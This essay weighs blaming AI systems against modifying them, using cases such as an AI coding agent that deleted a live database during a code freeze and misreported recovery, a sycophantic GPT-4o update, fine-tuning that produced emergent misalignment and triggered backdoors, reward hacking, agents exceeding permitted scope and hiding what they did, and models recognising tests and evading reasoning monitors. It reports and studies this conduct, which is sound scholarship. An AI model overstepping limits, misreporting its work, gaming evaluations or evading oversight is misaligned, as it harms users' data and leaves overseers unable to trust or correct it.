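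In a companion paper, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) go further and argue that an AI system's behaviour can show its "quality of will", roughly what it cares about and how much. They conclude that a system can be blameworthy for such behaviour, in the sense that it reflects on the system itself. If they are right, the bad ranking belongs to the car even when no person chose it, so there is something to blame apart from the company and the outcome.

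Even so, the woman could say that the car's priorities were unacceptable without resenting the car. That would serve protest and signalling about as well as resentment would, and it would be more accurate than accusing an innocent engineer. Altehenger and Menges might answer that such a statement is blame, given how broadly they describe blame. The dispute would then be only about whether anyone also needs to be angry with the machine, and the crossing and restaurant examples do not show that anyone does.

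Most protest should therefore go to companies, at least where the company could have prevented the harm. People would have the same reason to protest against the company if nobody could modify the car, and patching the car, however reliably, would not express to anyone that the woman had deserved better. So protest and signalling do not support the modifiability argument. If they do not require blaming the machine, that is because people have better targets.

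### Whether retraining can be a form of blame

The last function on the list, managing relationships, brings blame closest to modification. Altehenger and Menges take it from Scanlon, who sees blame as a change in a damaged relationship and applies this idea to organisations as well as friends. On his account, suspending trust in a ferry company after a fatal accident, for example by revoking its licence, is a form of blame.

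Altehenger and Menges illustrate the point with Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If his employer found that Stevens had drawn up a careless staff plan, he might give the task to another employee. They then imagine that an AI system has replaced Stevens, and that its users have trained it to put the staff plan before lesser jobs such as searching the internet for bargains. After working well for a long time, the system begins to put the bargains first, and its faulty plans lead to quarrels and unnecessary dismissals. The users stop relying on it and order a new one, which Altehenger and Menges count as blaming the old system.

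A silent patch is a poor way to manage relationships, because people can adjust their trust in a car only if they know how it has behaved. If the patch fails, pedestrians who never heard about the near miss will keep stepping out in front of the car. A plain warning from the company would be enough to prevent this, so the need to manage relationships gives people a reason to want information about the car, but not necessarily to resent it.

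The butler example is more awkward for the modifiability argument because ordering a new system is replacement, which is one kind of direct modification. If the users blame the old system by replacing it, nobody can recommend replacement as the alternative to blame. Scanlon's account can distinguish this from throwing out a wobbly ladder, where the householder also stops relying on the object but surely does not blame it. The account requires the blamed party to be able to make decisions and to meet the standards of the relationship regularly and not by accident. A ladder can't make decisions, but Altehenger and Menges think that many AI systems do, in the sense that they act on something like beliefs and goals.

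Floridi and Sanders (2004) also treat modification as a moral response to an AI system, but their reasoning is different. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. It only has to respond to its surroundings, change its state without outside prompting and be able to change the rules that govern those state changes. They call such an agent good if all its actions respect a moral threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For the car, the threshold might be a minimum distance from pedestrians at each speed.

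Floridi's later version of the argument, in *The Ethics of Information* (2013), describes what censuring such an agent would involve. He starts from the ways people are censured for breaking accepted conventions, and matches mild social disapproval with monitoring and modifying an artificial agent, isolation with moving it to a disconnected part of the network, and, at the extreme, execution with deleting it without a backup. He notes that antivirus software already offers much the same choices for an infected file. He also asks whether censure should apply only to the copy that misbehaved or to every copy of the same type. If all copies behave identically, the reasons for censuring one apply to the rest, though he warns that copies that keep learning may come to differ. A developer who patches a whole fleet after one near miss relies on the same reasoning.

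On this view the silent patch is already a censure of the car, but it does not follow that the patch is blame, and Floridi does not think it is. In the same chapter he argues that HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can be morally accountable as the source of the evil, but is "not responsible and hence not blameable" unless it also has a mental and intentional life. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, would reject even censure, which he considers rational only toward beings that can experience conscious states like pride and shame. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, is more open to holding machines responsible, but he concedes that his proposal departs from the robust kind of responsibility that people ascribe to one another.

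Retraining does not seem to be blame by itself. Suppose one engineer retrains the car because the city has lowered its speed limit. Another makes the same change to the weights because she thinks the car treated pedestrians as if they hardly mattered. Only the second engineer could be blaming the car. Likewise, a motorist may pay the same sum as a parking charge or as a fine, but only the fine expresses disapproval. The judgement behind retraining could make it a form of blame. The engineer might also make that judgement and then do nothing because that was the cheapest option.

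Her retraining of the car may still count as blame under Altehenger and Menges's broad description, because she is reacting to something bad about the car's behaviour. She can blame the car without telling anyone, just as a friend can silently think less of the driver who passed an accident without calling for help. If retraining does count as blame, the modifiability argument's conclusion that she should modify the car and not blame it contradicts itself, because she cannot modify the car for this reason without blaming it.

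A defender of the argument can easily remove the contradiction by replacing "blame" with "reproach" and recommending that the developer modify the car without also scolding it. The case of the two engineers doesn't count against that advice, which is probably what most people who prefer repair to blame had in mind. But the narrower argument depends entirely on whether a reproach can add anything once the developer knows about the fault. It clearly adds nothing for a car that cannot understand speech, but this is less clear for a system that reads the reproach and acts on it.

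## A coding agent that was scolded and then patched

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software, was building an app with Replit, an online service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He scolded the agent at length, and it apologised. Within days Replit began changing its software. Both methods of correction, scolding and patching, were therefore applied to the same agent, though not under controlled conditions.

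### What Lemkin had told the agent

Lemkin's first week went well. In posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. By the eighth day he had noticed the agent overwriting code, making changes he had not asked for and inventing data. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he got the agent to write an apology email, which he thought contained lies or half-truths.

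The next day Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. It contained records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had already declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and the agent had a written instruction to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

SaaStr's account of the incident counts eleven warnings in capital letters and treats them as warnings against changing code. The Register quotes Lemkin giving the same number just after it describes a database that the agent had filled with 4,000 fictional people, so some of the warnings may have been about invented data. Either way, Lemkin had made his wishes clear well before the agent deleted a database.

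The instructions were only text, and nothing in the software enforced them. The app used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent could run commands on it. SaaStr accepts a little of the fault, since no one there had considered that testing and live data might share a database.

### How the agent answered

In a message that PC Gamer quotes, the agent first reported that the database "appears empty" and that something must have happened since Lemkin last logged in, without mentioning a deletion. Lemkin then asked whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent confirmed that it had and listed its violations. It called the episode "a catastrophic failure on my part" and, when he asked why, replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, it answered 95.

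Lemkin's question had already mentioned the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze. Given a question like that and a record of the commands it ran, a language model can produce a fluent confession that reads like remorse, as this one does. "Panicked" is a common excuse in the human writing such models learn from, so it is poor evidence that anything like panic took place.

The confession also contained a serious error. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback could not restore it. On 19 July he found that the rollback worked. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the claim instead of relying on it. Testing the claim would have been useful and would not have required blaming the agent, whose apology did not make it more reliable on this point.

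Lemkin went back to work and tried another freeze on 20 July. The agent broke it seconds after he posted that such freezes could not be enforced. The Stack quotes Replit's instructions at the time, under which a rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including database changes and "AI conversation context". If Lemkin's rollback worked that way, it may have removed the previous week's reproaches from the text the agent read, which would make the broken freeze weaker evidence that they had failed.

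The eighth day is better evidence against reproach, because the apology came before any rollback of the lost database and a much worse fault followed a day later. But this involves only one customer and one agent, and nobody knows what the agent would have done if the customer had said nothing.

### What Replit changed

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a public post that weekend, reproduced by NDTV, that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. His engineers had begun separating development and production databases, and The Stack reports that a test version of the separation launched on the Monday. Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025) records that the company gave the agent access to Replit's own documentation on 1 August. SaaStr had blamed the false claim about rollbacks partly on the agent's lack of that access.

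Masad also promised a mode for discussing plans without changing the code. Replit's *Plan Mode* describes the resulting feature, in which the customer can ask questions and draw up a list of tasks, and the agent starts building only after the customer approves the list.

| Fault in July 2025 | Replit's change | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | The agent can read the production database but cannot change it | Changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one when the customer publishes the app |
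| The agent changed code during a freeze | Plan mode blocks changes to code and data | The agent can make unwanted changes once the customer returns to the ordinary building mode |
| The agent gave false advice about recovery | Access to documentation and easier restoring | The agent can still misread or misreport the documentation |

The first change is the strongest. Under the rules in Replit's *Development and production databases*, an agent could not run the same destructive command on the production database today. Publishing can still change live data in a more limited way, but Replit flags changes that might remove data and waits for the customer's approval. The protection took time to reach everyone. Under the older system, copies of an app could share the original's database, and Replit did not shut down those shared databases until June 2026.

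None of these announced changes altered the model's weights. Replit limited what the agent could do and gave it more to read, but the model could still be just as prone to ignoring a freeze. This hardly matters for the safety of the customer's data. The new permissions also protect customers who have never heard of Lemkin, whereas his scolding could at most have changed his own conversations.

The modifiability argument is very strong for this fault, because once the agent cannot write to live data, scolding it for deleting live data would prevent almost nothing. The argument is weaker for Lemkin's other complaints, that the agent invented data and gave false reports about tests. Replit can't simply remove the agent's ability to write data and reports, because customers are paying for it. Retraining might make such faults rarer, but until it does, the person best placed to object is the customer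 who notices that his database contains invented people.

SaaStr makes a similar complaint about the freeze. Plan mode lets a customer talk to the agent safely, but it doesn't let him have the agent build one feature while the rest of the code stays fixed. For that, he still has to tell the agent what not to change and hope it complies.

Blame did contribute to the patch, but indirectly. Lemkin could not change Replit's permissions himself, but he could embarrass the company. Masad began his statement by mentioning Lemkin's post, and added that Replit had heard the "'code freeze' pain loud and clear". The complaint informed the developer, as Altehenger and Menges would expect, and probably also pressed it to protect its reputation. None of this required Lemkin to think the agent blameworthy. In the same run of posts he called Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool" and asked how anyone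 could use it for live work.

### Whether a harsh tone improves the answer

Lemkin's capital letters follow a common belief that language models do better under pressure. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in May 2025 that models tend to do better when people threaten them. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested the idea in *Prompting Science Report 3* (2025). They added threats or offers of a tip to difficult multiple-choice questions, including 198 graduate-level science questions, and asked five OpenAI and Google models, including GPT-4o, each question 25 times. Neither threats nor tips generally had a significant effect on overall accuracy. The models did much better or much worse on some questions with a particular wording, but nobody could have predicted which.

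In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found that GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when questions were worded rudely. They wrote 50 questions on mathematics, science and history in five tones, from very polite to very rude, and gave the model all 250 versions. Average accuracy rose from 80.8 per cent with the very polite versions to 84.8 per cent with the very rude ones, a difference of two correct answers in 50.

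Later the same year, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai et al., 2025) compared very friendly, neutral and very rude prompts on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Its results pointed the other way, with rude prompts generally doing slightly worse, but the difference was statistically significant only on some humanities subjects, and tone hardly affected Gemini. Together, the three studies give little reason to think that harshness reliably helps. Newer models have also since replaced the ones they tested.

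These experiments measure how accurately models answer questions, which is very different from moral correction. A threat before a chemistry question is not a reproach for something the model has done, and getting the chemistry right doesn't mean the model has become more careful about other people's property. An experiment closer to Lemkin's case would let a coding agent break a code freeze, give half the copies a plain correction and the other half an angry one with the same content, and count how often each group broke the freeze again. A third group that received no correction would show how much the content itself helped.

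If the plain corrections worked as well as the angry ones, even a user with no access to the weights would have no need to reproach the agent, though he would still have to tell it what it had got wrong. Whether anger improves a correction matters more to him than whether reproach works as well as retraining, because he can choose his words but cannot retrain the model.

### Reproach and lasting memory

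A correction would be more useful if the agent kept it. Besides saving notes, some agents now store records of past attempts and retrieve the relevant ones for later tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, and mistakes in the stored records spread to later tasks.

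A stored reproach could keep an agent from repeating a mistake. Suppose an agent saves a record of clearing out a customer's database, and nothing in the record shows that anything went wrong. The agent may do the same to the next similar database. If the record also includes the customer's objection, which marks the action as a failure, the agent has some reason to choose differently.

Agents can also attach such labels without anyone complaining. In *ReasoningBank* (2025), Ouyang and colleagues had agents judge whether their own attempts had succeeded, draw general lessons from both successes and failures, and retrieve those lessons for later tasks. The agents then did better on web-browsing and software-engineering tests. This counts against the view that people must blame an agent before it can learn from a mistake. But the method relies on the agent recognising the mistake, and Lemkin's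 main complaint before the deletion was that his agent reported success when there was none. If an agent labels a faked test a success, someone else has to correct the label.

Neither experiment tested reproach. Even when an objection is stored, the software may fail to retrieve it if the next case looks different, or the model may read it and break the rule anyway, as Lemkin's agent did with instructions in its context.

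### Cogley's robots that learn from blame

The philosopher Zac Cogley thinks engineers should build the ability to learn from blame into some machines from the start. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* (The Gradient, 2023) is about future military robots that choose their own targets, and Cogley says his argument does not cover present weapons or those likely to arrive soon. He is answering Robert Sparrow, who objected that if such a robot commits a war crime, nobody may deserve punishment. The programmers may have taken every reasonable care, the commander did not choose the target, and the robot, Sparrow thinks, cannot suffer in the way punishment requires.

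Cogley's "Design Argument", which follows work by the psychologist Bertram Malle, starts from the difficulty of writing rules for dealing with people. Human behaviour is inventive and hard to predict, so no fixed program will cover every social situation. Even self-service checkouts need an employee nearby for the cases their makers did not foresee. A robot that works among people must therefore learn as it goes. People learn how to behave in unfamiliar situations largely from criticism and the threat of rejection, so a socially capable robot must be able to interpret and respond to criticism.

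Cogley calls the mechanism for this "machine guilt". The robot represents that it did the wrong thing and how serious the wrong was, and these representations cause it to revise how it ranks the actions open to it. It does not need to be conscious or to feel anything unpleasant. Guilt in people serves partly to correct errors, and Cogley gives the robot a mechanism with the same function. He leaves open whether that mechanism counts as guilt.

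By this definition, Lemkin's agent imitated the first two parts of guilt fairly well. It listed what it had done wrong and rated the severity at 95 out of 100. The third part, a change in what it would do next time, seems to have been missing. People can easily mistake an apology for machine guilt because it shows the parts that are visible in a chat window.

Cogley's Design Argument is weakest where it moves from the robot's need to learn to the need for blame. A robot in a new situation needs information that its programmers did not have, and the people around it often have that information. This supports correcting the robot on the spot, but people could do that without anger, as in the calm letter about the self-driving car.

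The variety of situations an agent faces also matters. Lemkin's freeze was a very simple rule, and a fixed permission enforced it better than learning had. The Design Argument is stronger where no permission can separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, for example when an agent has to judge whether made-up records are harmless placeholders or a way of hiding a fault. Most agents will face both kinds of case, and a developer can use permissions for the first while leaving people to correct the second.

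A robot that learns from the people around it can learn the wrong thing. In the case Cogley borrows from Sparrow, an airborne weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Cogley supposes it does so because friendly forces had recently suffered heavy losses after accepting a false surrender. If the weapon had spared the soldiers, its own side, still angry about the earlier trick, might have berated it for taking the risk. If it then revised its rankings in response, it would become more likely to commit the crime of bombing surrendering soldiers. Cogley counts only criticism from "relevant personnel", but here those personnel are the ones who are mistaken. Someone would have to check what the robot was learning, so a good part of the work of correcting it would return to the developer.

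Cogley then argues that a robot with machine guilt would deserve blame. On his view, a person deserves blame when the functions of blame, such as marking an act as wrong or getting the wrongdoer to acknowledge it, apply to that person, and both could apply to the robot. This idea differs from basic desert, and someone who thinks blame requires free will would not accept it.

He then defends something close to punishment. People could disable or destroy the robot in a way that expressed condemnation. If the robot and others learned from this, it would bring some of the benefits of punishing a soldier without the suffering. He adds that if this seems pointless for a robot even when it has the same good effects, people should ask whether punishing human beings is as reasonable as they assume.

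Near the end he asks why engineers should make the robot learn from punishment when they could build it to revise its rankings as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. He answers that either design could work and that the choice depends on how closely people want to copy the way they treat each other. If the only goal is correction, this answer seems to leave no reason to punish the robot. Telling it that it did wrong is cheaper than disabling it and leaves the army with a working robot. Destroying it could not improve that robot unless someone had kept a copy of its software.

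People cannot be built this way. A soldier may understand that he did wrong and do it again, and on some accounts the pain of guilt is what makes the lesson last. Cogley himself supposes that the robots would not need that pain. The better they responded to being told they had done wrong, the less reason anyone would have to punish them or even shout at them.

Cogley's remaining reason for punishing the robot does not concern its conduct. Sparrow had written that an army owes its enemies at least the acknowledgement that somebody should answer for their deaths, and Cogley thinks punishing the robot would help to give it. The families of the dead soldiers might well disagree. An army that ceremonially scrapped one robot and sent up an identical one the next morning would have given up little, and the families could reasonably prefer an admission of fault from the people who sent the first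 one. Masad publicly apologized to Lemkin, who had lost far less, and offered him a refund, and both meant more coming from Masad than the agent's own apology had.

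## Two OpenAI models that needed correction

Replit stopped its agent from deleting live data by restricting what the agent could reach, without changing the model's weights. Permission settings can't stop a chatbot from flattering people or make an agent report its work honestly. Developers usually have to retrain the model to correct faults like these, so the modifiability argument's reliability premise depends on how well training does what the developer wants. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has had trouble with this twice. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made a model flatter its users, and in September 2026 it shelved a model that overstepped its instructions.

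### How users' ratings taught a model to flatter

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of human raters to make their answers look better without improving them.

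During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users, and gives some signals more weight than others. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT's users can give responses. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

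An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a fault. A man tells a chatbot that he plans to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer points out the risk, and a flattering one praises his courage. On the main signal, the frank answer scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Users rate the frank answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up a share w of the total, the frank answer scores 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w.

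| Share of the score from ratings (w) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Suppose the share starts at 0.30 and engineers try two changes, each of which raises it by 0.15. Training still favours the frank answer with either change alone, but favours flattery with both. Because training keeps pushing towards whichever answer scores higher, a small lead can produce a large change in behaviour.

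A thumbs-down is the mildest form of disapproval on Bennett's scale of moral pressure, and a thumbs-up is a small piece of praise. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week. Few wrongdoers have had so much feedback, or had it applied so directly to whatever governs their conduct, and in this case the feedback helped make the model's behavior worse. The man with the restaurant plan has little reason to complain about an answer he enjoyed, and though he may be angry once his money is gone, he will have rated the answer before then.

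This doesn't show that thoughtful criticism would have had the same effect. A click doesn't include a reason, and most people who click are probably rating how pleasant or useful an answer was, not whether the model behaved well. Praise may also have done more damage than disapproval, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users' feedback also helped the company notice the problem over the following weekend. Still, anyone who hopes to improve a model by training it on people's reactions has to explain how the training will separate deserved criticism from disappointment at not being flattered.

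### Why the tests missed it and what the rollback restored

Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version on sets of test questions, asked experienced staff to try it, and ran an A/B test, which compared a small group of users' reactions to it with those of people using the old version. The new version did well on the test questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the new version, but that test could hardly have caught the sycophancy, because it measured users' approval, and training on users' approval was part of what had caused the fault.

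Some staff said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI corrected the model much faster than it diagnosed the problem. It rewrote the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. If a user had criticized ChatGPT for flattering him, it would probably have agreed, and perhaps flattered him again by praising his honesty.

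The rollback restored a version whose behaviour OpenAI already knew, although the company's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The rollback did not change how OpenAI trained and tested its models. To address that, the company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

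Direct modification caused this fault and then removed it within days. Because modification can leave a model worse than it was, it isn't always better than blame. But a company can easily limit the damage by restoring an earlier version, at least if it has kept one and notices the fault.

### Fine-tuning that spreads further than intended

Rolling back a model doesn't help if every earlier version has the same fault. The developer then has to train the model further, which can change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training examples.

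In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which someone asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or the future of humanity. Yet when the researchers asked the fine-tuned model ordinary open-ended questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on eight questions chosen for the paper, and less often on a wider set. The original GPT-4o never did so on the eight questions.

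Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the person in the example had requested it for a lesson on computer security. The original examples seem to have had this effect because they showed an assistant quietly harming somebody who trusted it, and the model learned something more general from that than a habit of writing bad code.

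The team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. That version gave its disturbing answers mostly when the trigger was present. A developer who didn't know the trigger could have tested the model thoroughly and found little wrong.

The experiment shows that the subject of a fine-tune isn't enough to predict its effect. It doesn't show how often real corrections go wrong, because no sensible developer would try to correct a model with this dataset. A company could still make a similar mistake by accident, for example by using a scorer that passes code containing hidden faults.

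The damage was surprisingly easy to reverse in some cases. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took models that had gone wrong in this way and fine-tuned them on good examples. A few hundred were enough to restore normal answers. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model that grew stronger with the bad behaviour, which might give developers an early warning.

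In another experiment, correction worked only partly. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting the scorer, which engineers call reward hacking. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including trying to sabotage research code. After ordinary safety training built from chat conversations, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a test done only in chat would have wrongly suggested that the correction had worked.

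More varied safety training did help, and so did training prompts that said exploiting the scorer was acceptable. With those prompts, the model still learned to cheat, but its behavior no longer became worse in general. Similarly, in Betley's study, training on the same insecure code did no wider damage when the person had asked for the code for a computer-security lesson. In both cases the researchers prevented harm by removing the suggestion that the model was doing something wrong. This doesn't show that reproaching a finished model would harm it, since the remedy works during training. But it is some evidence against the assumption that condemning an act is the natural way to keep a machine from doing worse.

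### A model OpenAI decided not to release

By 2026 OpenAI was more worried about agents exceeding their authority than about flattery. In July its agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes its research vice-president, Amelia Glaese, as saying that OpenAI had taken "a lot of care" to teach the model to stay within what users intended.

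The company's own tests suggested that this had worked. Drawing on what it had learned from the Hugging Face break-in, it built an evaluation that gives a model a hard or impossible task that might lead it to go beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI reported that, with the product's usual safeguards switched off, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its targets in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company found that the new model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

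In another test, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which malicious code is planted in software that other people install. The attacks were simulated, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes, and harmed no real systems. The two tests put the models in different situations, so their results are compatible. But someone who had seen only the fall from 48 per cent to zero would have thought that training had solved the problem.

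Less than four weeks after that release, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) gives the reasons, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report. In internal tests, the model went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user and was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". None of these reports gives a failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell how far short it fell.

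The model's improvement in another respect may be part of the explanation. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", where an agent gives up before finishing a difficult task. According to the Digital Trends article *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Jain told the Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

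An agent repairing a payroll program may find that it needs a password nobody has given it. A lazy agent stops there, while a persistent one may find a colleague's password in an old file and use it to finish the job. If the scorer checks only whether the payroll program works, training rewards the persistent agent. If the scorer penalises every unauthorised step too heavily, training may produce an agent that stops whenever it is unsure. The developer has many ways to change the model, but each correction affects both its persistence and its respect for limits, and only one of them changes in the direction she wants.

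After shelving the model, OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions of GPT-6. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) calls this a new version of Astra but doesn't say whether OpenAI made it by retraining the shelved model.

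The results for GPT-6.2 Astra were mixed. In the safety overview of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes from in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the model performed much like September's GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. Unreliable reporting was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's comparison does not cover that shelved model, so GPT-6.2 Astra may be a large improvement on what OpenAI had at the end of September, but its reporting was still less reliable than GPT-6 Astra's.

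GPT-6.2 Astra did better on reward hacking. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, found that it exploited the evaluation system in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. That was the lowest rate of any model in the comparison, and the rate for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8 per cent. Developers have broadly similar training methods available, so a gap this wide suggests that reliability depends heavily on how, and how intensively, a company applies them.

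The new model may also have moved some way back towards caution. In its guide for developers, described in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI warns that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear. OpenAI suggests instructing it to keep working on reversible steps and to check before destructive ones. Businesses that use the model can therefore adjust how cautious it is through the system prompt.

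OpenAI also made changes that did not depend on any model's good behaviour. On 20 September, a different model that was still in training and supposed to be working offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had resumed it, with their internet access cut off, by the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Like Replit, it blocked behaviour that it could not be sure of training away.

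### Training models that may notice a test

A developer can only learn whether a correction worked by testing the model or watching it in use. Tests become less informative if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, ran into this problem when they tried to train models not to act covertly, such as by withholding relevant information or secretly doing a task badly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, written principles that forbade covert action and deception, and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for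 o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

That is roughly a thirtyfold reduction, and it carried over to situations the models had not trained on. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be being tested. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers altered the reasoning. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened the idea that the situation was a test, and more common when they removed it. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models getting better at spotting tests.

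Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and never acts covertly when it does. A measured rate of 0.4 per cent would then mean that it acts covertly in 4 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, ten times the published figure. That might still be a worthwhile improvement, but the 4 per cent cannot be compared directly with the original 13 per cent, because the untrained model will also have recognised some of the tests.

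Tests can also underestimate how well a model behaves in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to check. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in use, so the test remained helpful for comparing models. A developer might therefore know that a correction had helped without knowing how much.

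OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The company now combines fixed tests with observation of models at work and with AI auditors that vary a situation until something goes wrong. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user, so they find some faults that fixed tests would miss.

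A fault looks easier to correct once somebody has identified it. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research themselves, had mitigated all ten of the failures they were set to work on. The main benefit is that a company can make many more attempts at correction if machines do the work. Mitigating a failure only makes it less frequent or less serious, though, and the ten targets couldn't include failures nobody had thought to look for. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025, for example, didn't include one for sycophancy.

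### Whether blame works where modification fails

The claim that direct modification dominates blame is hard to defend, because modification made GPT-4o worse, its effects can spread to unrelated behaviour, and a developer may not be able to tell whether it has worked. The more modest claim that blame is redundant can be true even if modification often fails. As with the salon's booking assistant, blame is worth adding only if it fixes enough of the faults that modification leaves behind.

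Reproaching the model probably wouldn't correct several of the faults described here. A flattering model is likely to respond with more flattery. A user can't reproach an agent for a false report of its work until he has found out what it really did, which is the difficult part. A model that behaves well whenever there are signs that somebody is checking might treat an angry message as one of those signs, and improve only until the conversation moved on. This last possibility is a guess, but it fits the pattern that Schoen and colleagues found.

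Blame is more likely to make sense when an agent has misunderstood its limits. OpenAI describes an agent that a user had told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover security alerts as well, so it switched them off. Training had not prevented the mistake, and a sentence from the user could have corrected it for the rest of the session. But that sentence, like the calm letter about the self-driving car, would not need to express anger.

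None of these experiments measured the effect of a reproach. The experiment outlined for Lemkin's coding agent could do so if it were run on cases in which a model still acts covertly after the anti-deception training. Even a good result would mean that blame could do little to reduce faults like this one. The measured rate of covert action for o3 after training was about 4 in 1,000 runs. If a reproach prevented a repetition in one of every five such cases, it would help in fewer than one run in 1,000, and only where somebody had noticed the action. If the true rate is ten times higher, blame could help in more cases, but the extra cases are the ones that tests don't reveal, and users may well miss them too.

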